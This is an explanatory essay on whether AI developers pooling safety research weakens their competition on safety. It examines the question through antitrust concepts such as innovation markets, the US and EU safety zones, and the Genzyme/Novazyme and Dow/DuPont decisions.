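# Whether pooling safety research reduces competition on safety quality

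## What pooling safety research means and why it might reduce competition

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for the same customers. They also spend money on making those systems less dangerous by looking for prompts that get round a model's safeguards, testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and working on training methods that make a model behave as its makers intend. They now do some of this work together. Pooling safety research means any arrangement in which rival developers share safety findings, test each other's systems, fund research jointly or agree common safety standards. The case for pooling is that when one company has already found a dangerous flaw, its rivals should not have to discover it for themselves.

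Antitrust enforcers have long worried that rivals who do research together stop trying to outdo each other. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to share every safety technique they discover. A company that found a better safeguard could not sell it as its own for long, because its rivals would soon have it too, and a company that found nothing would still get the safeguard. Each company might therefore have less reason to try to be safer than the other two. Safety quality, meaning how well a product avoids causing harm, could fall to a level that all three companies tolerate. It could also rise, because every product would use the discoveries of three laboratories instead of one. Which outcome is more likely depends a good deal on what the companies share.

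### Five forms of pooling

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) assesses which of fourteen proposed forms of AI cooperation might breach EU competition law. Five broader forms are enough to examine competition on safety.

**Sharing findings** is the lightest form of pooling. One developer tells the others about an accident, a near miss, a way around its safeguards or a training method that worked. Each company keeps its own budget and researchers, and decides alone what to do with what it hears. A developer loses little by warning rivals that a certain trick defeats most models, but sharing the technique that stops the trick may mean giving up a selling point.

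**Testing each other's models** goes a step further, because it lets a competitor look for weaknesses in a company's product. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025 on models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from giving each other access to unreleased models. Such testing could increase or reduce rivalry. If the results are published, customers can compare the models, which gives the weaker company a reason to catch up. Private results give that company advice without the added pressure from customers.

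**A jointly funded research body** has one shared budget in place of what might have been several. It can fund work that no member would pay for alone, but members can also use it as an excuse to cut their own teams. Members could contribute computing power as well as money. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects shared computing to allow more intensive testing and to help smaller laboratories.

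**Common standards** come in two kinds, which people often confuse. Some only provide an agreed way to measure how bad a given failure is, without limiting how many failures are acceptable. These make it easier for customers to see which company is ahead. Others set a minimum that a model must meet before release. A minimum stops the worst conduct, but every company also learns from it how much safety is enough to get by.

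**Joint limits on release** are the most drastic. Felstead describes coordinated pausing, in which a developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them stop developing that type of model until they have dealt with the risk. The companies are mostly sharing a decision about when to sell, and the research is secondary.

Actual arrangements mix these. An industry body that writes standards will probably also run tests, and its members will pay for both.

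### What antitrust law protects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on agreements between firms, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Its European counterpart is Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Hua and Belfield note that breaching it can bring fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Both laws are best known for prohibiting price fixing, but a buyer who pays the same price for a worse product also loses out, so the law protects competition on quality too, including safety. The US Supreme Court took that view in 1978 in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from bidding competitively and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence and counted safety among the things that competition improves.

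American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and dividing up markets, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without asking whether the particular agreement did any harm. They judge most other agreements, normally including research ventures, under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Joint limits on release are at greater legal risk because an agreement to hold back a product looks like an agreement to restrict output. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of several US developers agreeing to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, so that foreign laboratories cannot copy the models' abilities by training on their outputs. Such an agreement could be illegal per se even though its purpose is security.

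A fall in safety quality is harder to spot than a rise in price. Prices are public, but nobody observes how much a company would have spent on safety if it had not joined a pool.

### Public goods and spillovers

Economists have their own reason to think that competing firms will do too little safety research. A published safety method is a public good, meaning that one developer can use it without using it up and that others cannot easily be excluded from it. The benefit to others who did not pay for the research is called a spillover. A company deciding how much to spend will count what the research does for itself and leave out most of what it does for rivals, their customers, and bystanders whom an accident would have harmed.

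A developer that keeps a safety method secret prevents its rivals from using it and can hope to win customers with it. Economists call the sales a firm takes from rivals by improving its product "business stealing," and the prospect of those sales is a large part of why firms improve their products. A pool whose members share only among themselves falls between secrecy and publication, because the method is available to every member but not to outsiders.

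An invented example shows how sharing results can discourage safety research and how splitting the cost can encourage it. Suppose a safety technique costs $10 million to develop. It saves its developer $4 million in accidents and lawsuits and, as long as rivals lack it, brings in another $8 million of profit from customers who switch. A company working alone gains $12 million for $10 million, so it goes ahead. If it has promised to share everything at once, it loses the $8 million and would be spending $10 million to save $4 million, so it drops the project. Yet the technique would have saved three companies $4 million each, or $12 million in all, which is more than it cost. If the three split the cost at about $3.3 million each, the project is worthwhile for each of them.

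So an agreement to share results can prevent research that would have gone ahead under an agreement to share costs. The calculations also leave out everyone who is neither a developer nor a customer, although if the technology is dangerous enough, most of the benefit may go to them.

### The argument for harm

In competition law, a theory of harm is a step-by-step account of how an agreement would damage competition. A theory of harm for pooling safety research needs four premises.

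1. Developers compete on safety, and someone benefits from their doing so.
2. Pooling weakens each member's reason to invest in safety.
3. Too few independent research efforts remain outside the pool to keep up the pressure on its members.
4. The gains from pooling, chiefly less duplicated work and wider use of what anyone finds, do not make up the loss.

All four premises have to hold. If customers cannot tell a safer model from a less safe one, or do not care, there may be no competition on safety to lose. If members invest mainly because they fear their own accidents, sharing will not change much. A strong laboratory outside the pool could force the members to keep pace with it. Even a loss of rivalry could be worth accepting if one company's discovery then protects the users of every model. The following sections examine each premise in turn.

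The usual case for pooling and the case against it conflict on the first premise. People who want AI developers to cooperate mostly describe competition between them as a race to the bottom, as Felstead does, in which each company cuts corners on safety to ship sooner. If so, competition lowers safety, and an agreement that softens competition does good. Hua and Belfield, who also favour cooperation, write that responsible development is "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies, and that those who fall short can suffer commercially. They offer this as a reason to think cooperation is feasible, but if companies do compete on safety, a pool could weaken that competition. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company can compete on the safety its customers notice while cutting corners on risks that fall on everybody else.

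### What AI developers pool today

The main standing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, as Just Security points out, and neither is any start-up. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange three kinds of information: flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, and that they plan to try sharing with developers outside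 the Forum. The Forum gives no figures for how much information members have shared or what they did with it.

Joint funding exists on a small scale. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of somewhat more than $10 million for independent research, started in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. For comparison, Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one AI specialist away from Apple for more than $200 million. The fund is probably too small to lead any company to close its in-house safety team. The Forum has also produced a common measurement standard. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for scoring jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do and how easy they are to find and use, but it does not limit how many a company may tolerate.

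This is fairly timid, and antitrust seems to be part of the reason. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect Chinese laboratories copying their models, and had not talked about how to counter it.

A more ambitious plan came to light in September 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing such a body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace of development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with the other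 two on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as a precedent. The idea went back to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

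By late September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. It is still unclear what enforcement powers the body would have. This matters because a standard that members can ignore will neither raise safety much nor hold it down.

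Objections came quickly, including a class action over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports two others. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading laboratories' plans "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers against new competitors. These complaints concern how the plans would affect outsiders, particularly who writes the rules and who cannot afford to follow them. They may well be justified. But a pool could be fair to outsiders and still leave its members with less reason to try hard on safety, a possibility that has received much less attention.

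Most writing on AI and antitrust starts from the opposite worry, that the law deters beneficial cooperation. Hua and Belfield say they want the forms of cooperation they examine to be lawful and to succeed, and they do not try to weigh competition law's benefits for AI governance against its drawbacks. Felstead grants that agreements between competitors can "reduce the participants' economic incentive to compete", but holds that laboratories cooperating on safety would still compete through their comparative advantages. He may be right about speed, price and ability, but his argument does not address whether they would still compete on safety. The Just Security article, written by people who helped develop a July 2026 bill to protect such cooperation, relies on a good faith requirement, among other safeguards, to prevent abuse. Good faith does not prevent the harm in the second premise, because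 three companies can share everything they find with the best of intentions and each can still decide to look for a little less.

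## Innovation markets: the 1995 test for competition in research

The third premise of the argument for harm is that too few independent research efforts remain outside the pool. In the 1990s, US antitrust agencies developed a way to test this kind of premise. They treated research as something firms compete in, defined the relevant area of research, and counted the rivals working in it.

### How the agencies define an innovation market

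On 6 April 1995 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property*, which cover licences for patents, copyrights, trade secrets and know-how. Section 3.2.3 defines an innovation market as "the research and development directed to particular new or improved goods or processes", together with the close substitutes for that research. The agencies needed the concept because an agreement can affect products that do not exist yet, which have no prices or sales to examine. They meant to look only at ordinary markets for goods when those markets captured an agreement's effects well enough.

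A close substitute is anything that would stop a monopolist of the research from slowing it down. Suppose one organisation controlled every project to develop a certain drug and wanted to save money by taking longer. If an outside laboratory would overtake it, or patients would stay with an existing drug, the delay might lose more money than it saved, so the laboratory and the existing drug both belong in the market. In *The 1995 Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property*, a speech presenting the new rules for the Justice Department, Gilbert (1995) explained that the agencies would look for the smallest collection of research efforts, technologies and goods that a monopolist could profitably hold back.

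The agencies would define an innovation market only when the ability to do the research "can be associated with specialized assets or characteristics of specific firms". A test site or a rare technical skill could qualify. If anybody with a desk and a computer can do the research, a group of firms cannot hold it back by agreeing among themselves.

The guidelines illustrate this with two metallurgy companies that agree to license each other their future patents on a new component for jet turbines. Developing the component requires the ability to work with materials of very high tensile strength, so the agencies ask who else has that ability and a reason to use it. If they can identify those firms and there are only a few, they may define an innovation market and examine whether the licence would harm it. If there are many such firms, in the turbine business or elsewhere, they conclude that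 the research is competitive and that the two companies are unlikely to do much damage. If they cannot reasonably identify the firms, they do not define a market.

A promise to share future patents can make the next invention less worth pursuing, while sharing an existing invention comes too late to discourage it. In section 5.5 the agencies warned that a pool may discourage research if members must license current and future technology to each other at minimal cost, because each can "free ride on the accomplishments of other pool members". This is nearly the same as the second premise of the argument for harm. The agencies expected problems only where the pool covered a large fraction of the potential research in the market, a condition that relates to the third premise.

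### Origins and the change of name

Rapp's *The Misapplication Of The Innovation Market Approach To Merger Analysis* traces the idea to a 1984 statute on cooperative research, but dates its first use in the 1990s form to 1993, when the Justice Department challenged the sale of General Motors' Allison Transmission Division to the German company ZF Friedrichshafen. Allison and ZF were the world's largest makers of medium and heavy automatic transmissions for trucks and buses. As Gilbert explained, they competed in Europe but only in some of the relevant American markets. Looking only at US sales would have missed the harm to American buyers who had never had a choice between the two companies but stood to benefit from their rivalry in designing new transmissions.

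The specialised assets in that case were the companies' factories, which the Department described as the only sites for testing new designs. The companies dropped the deal soon after the complaint. Rapp argues that the Department already had enough evidence from ordinary product markets to oppose the deal, so the case did not rely much on the new theory.

Gilbert and his Justice Department colleague Steven Sunshine set out the reasoning in a 1995 article. As Rapp summarises their procedure, an agency first identifies the research that overlaps and the other firms that could do it. The agency then asks whether firms that slowed their research would lose sales to competing products, measures how concentrated the research is, and considers whether combining the projects would make them more productive. The question about competing products is easy to overlook when counting rivals. A company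 that would lose customers by neglecting safety has a reason to keep working on it even if hardly anyone else does.

The agencies brought more than a dozen merger cases in the 1990s that relied at least partly on innovation markets, according to FindLaw's *Merger Policy & Innovation*. When they revised the licensing guidelines in January 2017, they changed the term to "research and development markets", according to WilmerHale's *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Antitrust and Intellectual Property Guidelines* (2017). The Department of Justice's *2017 Update of the Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (2017) states that the revision was not intended to change how the agencies enforce the law. Mondaq reports that the agencies did not adopt a suggestion from George Mason University's Global Antitrust Institute to limit the use of such markets.

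### How many rivals are enough

The 1995 guidelines include a "safety zone" of agreements that the Department of Justice and the FTC will not normally challenge. The two agencies created another in April 2000, in guidelines on collaborations between competitors. The EU's rules on research agreements, Regulation 2023/1066, rely on market shares.

| Rules | What they cover | Test for a presumption of safety |
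|---|---|---|
| US licensing guidelines, 1995 | Licences for intellectual property and know-how | Four or more other independent entities with the assets and incentive to do closely substitutable research, where market shares are unavailable or misleading |
| US collaboration guidelines, 2000 (withdrawn December 2024) | Joint ventures and other collaborations between competitors | Three or more other independent research efforts with the necessary assets and incentive |
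| EU Regulation 2023/1066 | Research and development agreements | Combined market share of no more than 25% if the parties are competitors; no count of research efforts |

The American counts can allow a larger combined share than the 20% of each affected market to which the 1995 safety zone ordinarily limits the parties. If three firms pool their research and four equally capable ones stay outside, the three make up about 43% of the field and still pass the 1995 count. With three outsiders, which is enough under the 2000 rule, they would make up half. The European Commission proposed a similar count of three outside efforts in 2022 but dropped it from the final regulation, keeping a power to withdraw the exemption from particular agreements.

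Falling outside the 1995 safety zone does not make an agreement illegal, and the agencies expected the great majority of licences outside it to be lawful. In another of their examples, three of the largest producers of a plastic used in bottles plan joint research on a biodegradable version and will license the results only to each other. The agencies would ordinarily expect no harm if there were at least four comparable outsiders. If there were fewer, they would ask whether the venture gives its members the incentive and ability to cut back research together and, if that risk is significant, whether the gains make up for it.

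Nothing has replaced the 2000 guidelines. In response to the agencies' inquiry about new guidelines, the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urged the agencies to preserve the old text's key themes, and TechFreedom (2026) proposed a revised safety zone for research.

### Who is left if three AI developers pool

Applying the same test to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead of the three plastics producers means checking whether four comparable outsiders exist. The answer depends on what the research needs.

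Some safety research needs few resources. Anyone with an account can discover a jailbreak, and a university group can study how training affects behaviour using a smaller, downloadable model. But testing whether a new safeguard holds up in the most capable model requires access to that model, permission to retrain it and a great deal of computing power, which few organisations have. The model is then much like the Allison and ZF factories, because it is the only place where anyone can test the invention. People who know how to train such models are also scarce, judging by what companies pay to hire them.

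It is less clear whether universities and nonprofits count as rivals. The 2000 guidelines list what to consider: the scale and timing of the outside research, and the researchers' funding, access to skilled people and other assets, and ability to bring results to market "either acting alone or through others". Many academic groups have the skill and independence but not the money, and they can usually study a model only after its release.

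Academic researchers also depend on others to put their findings into products. Suppose a university publishes a better way to stop models from helping with weapons. A pool's members can adopt it or ignore it. If a developer outside the pool adopts it and wins customers, the members have to respond. Without such a developer, the finding adds to public knowledge about safety, but the pool faces no more competition than before. Academic research can therefore make up for discoveries that a pool fails to make, but it cannot force the members to use them. Academic research could also become less independent if the pool funds it. The existing AI Safety Fund is too small for this to matter much, but a fund a hundred times larger might not be.

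The narrowest candidate market is research on protections for one model family, such as Anthropic's Claude. Only Anthropic can retrain Claude, so taken literally this market has one participant and a pool has no competition to reduce. But the market also includes close substitutes, which can be goods as well as research. If Claude's safeguards fell behind, customers who cared could switch to OpenAI's or Google's models, so those companies' work on their own safeguards puts pressure on Anthropic. A more sensible narrow market is research on safeguards for all of the most capable models.

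In that market, whether there are enough outsiders depends on which companies are counted. Meta and SpaceXAI are plausible outsiders. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, but their large investments in Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, give them less reason to take business from those companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have the skills, but they put little pressure on the pool if its customers would never buy a Chinese model. Counting only Meta and SpaceXAI gives two outsiders, too few for either American safety zone, while counting all six companies satisfies both. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already exchange findings with the three leaders through the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum is the pool, the outsiders are SpaceXAI, the Chinese laboratories and smaller companies such as Cohere.

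A broad market would include all research on alignment, meaning work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Many universities, nonprofits, government institutes and companies do some of this research, easily enough to meet the number the test requires, and three developers could hardly hold it all back. The agencies might not even define a market, because so much of the work requires no specialised assets. Either way, the argument for harm fails on its third premise.

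Gilbert's rule about the smallest collection helps to choose between these answers. It favours the narrow market if the owners of the most capable models could slow down research on safeguards without outsiders catching up. They probably could for defences that developers have to build into the model, but probably not for discovering jailbreaks or working out theory. A pool that exchanges jailbreaks should therefore worry an antitrust agency much less than one whose members promise to share every future safeguard with each other.

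### Whether more rivals mean more innovation

Counting research rivals is useful only if having more of them produces more innovation, which economists have debated for decades. Rapp objects that the approach assumes both that concentrating research in fewer hands reduces the amount of research and that less research means less innovation. He finds little basis for either assumption. He cites a survey of the statistical evidence by the economist F. M. Scherer, who concluded that neither firm size nor concentration seemed to have an important effect on innovation. George Hay also doubted that more research rivals would bring more innovation, as did Dennis Carlton and Robert Gertner.

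Research spending is an unreliable measure of innovation in safety. A company that stops repeating its rivals' experiments may spend less on safety and learn more, so a fall in spending after a pool forms would not, on its own, show that the pool had done harm.

On concentration, the defenders have a stronger reply when there are very few rivals. At FTC hearings in 1995, economists could not agree on a general link between competition and innovation. But none ruled out harm when the last two companies working on an entirely new product merge, according to a staff report quoted in *Statement of Chairman Timothy J. Muris* (2004). The report recommended using innovation markets cautiously, and only where there were very few competitors. The narrow market for safeguards may well be such a case. *Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* cites the economist Daniel Rubinfeld for the view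 that fewer and less diverse innovators are likely to mean less innovation, higher prices or lower quality. Diversity matters because counting laboratories overstates competition if they are all trying the same thing.

Rapp also argues that firms will find it hard to collude on doing less research, because research is secret and each firm can cheat by quietly doing more and getting ahead. This argument works well for cartels but is weaker for a safety pool, whose members give up some of that secrecy by reporting their findings to each other. The harm also doesn't require collusion. In the earlier $10 million example, the developer dropped its project because sharing the result had made it unprofitable. Rapp's argument suggests that members may hold back their best ideas, which would preserve some competition but make the pool less useful.

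His most awkward point for the agencies is that if combining research projects gives firms power to hold back innovation, then a research joint venture in a concentrated market is "a cartel, pure and simple". Yet Congress and the agencies have treated such ventures favourably. The agencies can answer that they do examine them, as the plastics example shows, and that a venture can also pay for research that nobody would fund alone. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that the number of rivals alone cannot settle whether a venture holds back innovation, which also depends on whether members share costs or only results.

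### Genzyme and Novazyme

The FTC challenged pharmaceutical mergers on these grounds for a decade before its commissioners explained their reasoning in detail. *Merger Enforcement in Innovation Markets* (Wald and Feinstein, 2004) points out that every earlier case had ended in a settlement with little economic reasoning. The debate became public in a case involving Pompe disease, a rare and often fatal muscle disorder that had no effective treatment at the time.

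In September 2001 Genzyme, a large biotechnology company, bought Novazyme, a start-up with about 80 employees, for about $120 million. They were the only two companies still working independently on enzyme replacement for the disease. US law gave the first approved treatment seven years of exclusivity, which a later treatment could overcome only by proving superior. The purchase reduced the innovation market from two competitors to one, yet the FTC closed its investigation on 13 January 2004 by three votes to one, with Harbour not participating.

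Muris, the chairman, did not think that going from two research programmes to one proved anything by itself. He asked whether either company would have changed its research in response to the other, and found no evidence of a "race to market". Genzyme wanted to be first with a treatment. Novazyme's programme was at an early stage, with perhaps a 20% chance of success, but it might later produce a better treatment. Muris thought each company would want to finish as soon as possible whatever the other did.

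Muris accepted that Genzyme might have a reason to delay Novazyme's product if its own succeeded, since the new treatment would take sales from the old one. But Genzyme had put Novazyme's chief executive, two of whose children had the disease, in charge of the combined programme. It had also promised Novazyme's former shareholders up to $87.5 million if products using Novazyme's technology won approval in time. Muris also saw benefits from the merger. Genzyme had compared all four enzymes it had access to, and the results helped the Novazyme team avoid dead ends. Genzyme's own programme had about a 25% chance of failing, in which case patients would need Novazyme's to succeed quickly.

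Thompson (2004), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson*, drew the opposite conclusion from many of the same facts. He held that a merger to monopoly should be presumed harmful in research as in any other market. Genzyme could no longer lose the race and could decide alone whether to slow either programme. The $87.5 million gave it a reason to miss the deadlines, and the chief executive had left after about a year. Genzyme had also postponed its projected launch of the Novazyme product from 2005 to between 2009 and 2011. Muris attributed the delay to scientific difficulties. Thompson replied that nobody could observe how fast an independent Novazyme would have gone, and that the companies could have gained the same benefits from a narrower joint venture while continuing to compete.

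Genzyme later won approval for Myozyme, the first treatment for Pompe disease. The approval does not settle the dispute, which was mostly about whether a second and better treatment would arrive later than it should.

Muris's question is the right one to ask about a safety pool. If Anthropic cut its work on safeguards, would OpenAI cut back too? If each company is mainly worried about its own accidents, even a pool with no rivals outside it may do little harm, and comparing safeguards could help its members as comparing enzymes helped Genzyme. If the companies are racing each other, a pool with only two rivals outside it is a serious concern. Thompson's alternative is easier for AI developers to arrange, since they can share some research while keeping separate laboratories. But his difficulty with evidence is worse for AI, because developers seldom say when they expect a new safeguard to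 be ready, whereas Novazyme had announced dates against which delays could be measured.

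## Dow/DuPont: harm to innovation before any product exists

Genzyme and Novazyme were at least developing identifiable treatments for a known disease. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, went further in its decision of 27 March 2017 on the merger of two American chemical companies, Dow and DuPont. It concluded that the merger would reduce research into pesticides that nobody had discovered yet. AI safety research often has no identifiable future product either, so the decision is an obvious model for anyone who suspects that a safety pool would do harm, although members of a pool, unlike Dow and DuPont, remain separate companies.

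### From five researchers to four

A company looking for a new pesticide first screens large numbers of molecules for an active ingredient, which takes at least three or four years. It then spends at least another five or six years testing formulations for safety and effectiveness. As the cost of this work rose, companies merged or gave up. Petit (2018), in *Innovation Competition, Unilateral Effects and Merger Control Policy*, cites figures showing that about 50 companies were developing pesticides in the 1960s, compared with six large ones and some smaller ones by 2010.

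The Commission counted five companies that covered the whole process worldwide, from discovery to sale: BASF, Bayer, Syngenta, Dow and DuPont. The merged company would have faced only three comparable rivals, in an industry that is very hard to enter, according to Agronomist & Arable Farmer's *Commission clears merger between Dow and DuPont, subject to conditions*. Particular areas of research had even fewer competitors.

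The Commission called these areas "innovation spaces", meaning research targets over which companies compete before any product exists. In this industry, it defined the targets by crop and pest. Two companies looking for a new way to kill broadleaf weeds are in the same space even if neither knows whether it will find one. The idea is close to the American concept of an innovation market, and Landman (2021), in *From innovation markets to innovation spaces in Europe*, dismisses it as a new phrase for an old concept.

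Where Dow and DuPont were researching in the same area, the European Commission expected the merged company to stop, delay or redirect one of the competing projects. It also expected less research across the industry, because the merged company would employ fewer scientists and aim for fewer new products than the two had separately. It thought this wider decline would probably be "significantly larger" than the loss of overlapping projects. The Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2017) records that representatives of nine member states agreed with both findings.

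### Why a merged company would do less research

Suppose Dow is looking for a better insecticide for rice, and DuPont already sells one or may soon discover one. If Dow succeeds, many of its customers will be farmers who would otherwise have bought from DuPont. While the companies are separate, DuPont's lost sales don't reduce Dow's profit. After a merger, the same owner bears that loss, so the discovery is worth less to it and another year of screening molecules is harder to justify. The same applies to DuPont's research.

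Economists had long used this reasoning to explain why merged rivals raise prices. When one brand's price goes up, some of the customers who leave it switch to the other, so a company that owns both loses less. The Commission had already extended the reasoning to research when Novartis bought GlaxoSmithKline's cancer drugs in 2015. Both companies had clinical programmes for the same cancers, and the Commission noted that a single owner would see each programme as a threat to the other's sales. In Dow/DuPont, it applied the reasoning to discoveries that had not yet been made but might take sales from one another.

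A merger discourages more research in this way when one firm's discovery would have taken customers from the other. If a new Dow insecticide would mostly have taken sales from Bayer, merging with DuPont does little to reduce Dow's incentive to develop it. The Commission therefore needed evidence that Dow and DuPont were close rivals in research.

### The evidence and the remedy

Much of that evidence came from the companies' own files. Petit considers this reliance on internal documents the main difference from earlier cases. The Commission said it had specific evidence that the merged company would have cut its spending on new products. It also drew on past research spending and patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents often cited. *Innovation Effects in Dow/DuPont* points out that the patent analysis covered the broad categories of herbicides, insecticides and fungicides,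 but not the many innovation spaces within them. The analysis therefore supports the finding about the industry better than the finding about particular spaces.

On 17 February 2017, eight months after notifying the merger, the companies made a final offer to sell a large part of DuPont's pesticide business and almost all of its global research organisation. Selling only the overlapping products would have protected farmers from higher prices but would still have cut the number of research organisations from five to four. The competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said the decision protected "innovation for safer and better products" (eFeedLink, 2017).

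The buyer was FMC, an American chemical company that Petit lists among those that had given up discovering pesticides. The remedy therefore brought a company back into discovery instead of moving laboratories from one active rival to another. Norton Rose Fulbright's *What's new in innovation?* notes that the US Justice Department reviewed the same merger and did not think the concerns about innovation merited the same remedy. The two authorities were examining much the same companies and industry, which suggests that their decisions depended a good deal on how far each was willing to predict effects on innovation.

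### Objections to the decision

Petit's legal objection in *Innovation competition and merger policy* is mainly that the Commission introduced a new theory of harm in the middle of a case instead of consulting on it first. He calls the change from earlier practice small but significant. Part of the change was that the Commission did not define a relevant market, the usual first step in deciding who competes with whom. In earlier pharmaceutical and pesticide cases, it had started from products on sale or in development. When General Electric bought Alstom's turbine business in 2015, the Commission could name the turbines that GE planned to drop. In Dow/DuPont, it conceded that it "may not be able to identify precisely" which projects would end.

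A company cannot easily rebut a prediction about projects that nobody has named. *EU Merger Control and Harm to Innovation*, by Mario Todino and others, centres its critique on causation, and its subtitle describes a walk to freedom "from the Chains of Causation". The Commission can reply that it did define the scope of innovation competition, though not as a product market, and that the national representatives accepted its definition. If it had to list the projects that would be dropped, it could rarely protect early research, because companies often have not yet chosen them. This reply is fair for spaces where both companies were visibly at work, but weaker for the industry as a whole, where the claim concerns the total amount of research and the Commission had fewer details to offer.

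The economic dispute began with a model that the Commission's chief economist, Tommaso Valletti, published with two colleagues three days before the decision. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said the model showed that merging companies "always" reduce their innovation efforts. Officials insisted that the decision contained nothing novel. In *An innovative leap into the theoretical abyss* (2017), RBB Economics, a consultancy that advises companies on mergers, called the theory much broader and more speculative than those in other recent cases. The economists Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo showed that the model's result depends on the merged company continuing to fund both laboratories. If the company does better by concentrating its money in one, a merger can make a discovery more likely.

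Petit doubts that reasoning about prices applies to research without adjustment. A company can change a price overnight, but it cannot easily dismiss specialised scientists or resell their equipment. If it moves a team from a crowded innovation space to a neglected one, farmers may be better off. Two laboratories can also keep competing under one owner, and DuPont was known for letting its divisions run their own research. The difficulty of cutting research mostly affects when the harm occurs, since a company that cannot close a laboratory this year can still decline to replace the people who leave. Petit's redirection argument is harder to reject, because the Commission treated redirection as a harm without showing that the new work would be worth less than the old.

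Evidence from the hard disk drive industry also counts against the claim that mergers always reduce innovation. In 2011 and 2012, Seagate and Western Digital bought two competitors between them, reducing the number of makers from five to three. Petit cites a study for the Commission which found that only Toshiba's patenting and growth in research spending fell. Toshiba had bought neither competitor and was already rumoured to be leaving the business. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but neither buyer showed the fall in research that the theory predicts.

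The German economist Wolfgang Kerber was more sympathetic. He had argued before the case that authorities should assess rivalry in research directly rather than through product markets. That argument does not require every merger of innovators to reduce research. The decision is more convincing where it relies on what Dow and DuPont planned to do than where it relies on a general prediction about companies that merge.

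### From one decision to general guidelines

The Commission applied the same approach almost a year later to the merger of Bayer and Monsanto, which Shearman & Sterling's *Bayer Monsanto EC continues aggressive divestments to address concerns* (2018) treats as part of the same shift towards more intervention. The approach does not always lead to a finding of harm. The Commission also applied it to Pfizer's purchase of the cancer drug company Seagen, which it cleared without conditions in 2023, according to the Global Legal Post's *European Union*.

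On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines to replace those of 2004 and 2008. They will apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the new guidelines give innovation more attention and include an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving research projects and innovative start-ups.

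The draft merger guidelines that the Commission published in April 2026 turned the two findings of Dow/DuPont into separate categories. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* calls them specific innovation competition, where the companies' research projects overlap, and general innovation competition, where the companies have similar abilities to innovate across an industry. The draft also proposed thresholds for when a merger would normally be safe, including at least three independent innovators remaining and a share of at most 25% of an innovation space, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines* (2026).

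These guidelines cover mergers, whereas a safety pool would normally fall under Article 101. An official assessing whether a pool harmed research would probably still borrow from the guidelines.

### Why a pool is different from a merger

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would remain separate companies with separate profits in a safety pool. If Anthropic built a safeguard that won customers from OpenAI, Anthropic would keep the gain and OpenAI would bear the loss, just as they would without a pool. The central mechanism in Dow/DuPont would therefore be mostly absent.

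Shareholdings can still weaken a company's incentive to compete with a rival. Google owns part of Anthropic, so its stake loses a little value whenever it wins a customer from Anthropic. In Dow/DuPont the Commission treated the big pesticide companies' shared investors as an "element of context", though economists disagree about how much such holdings matter. Google's stake would exist without a pool, so it is a reason to watch Google and Anthropic closely but not an objection to pooling itself.

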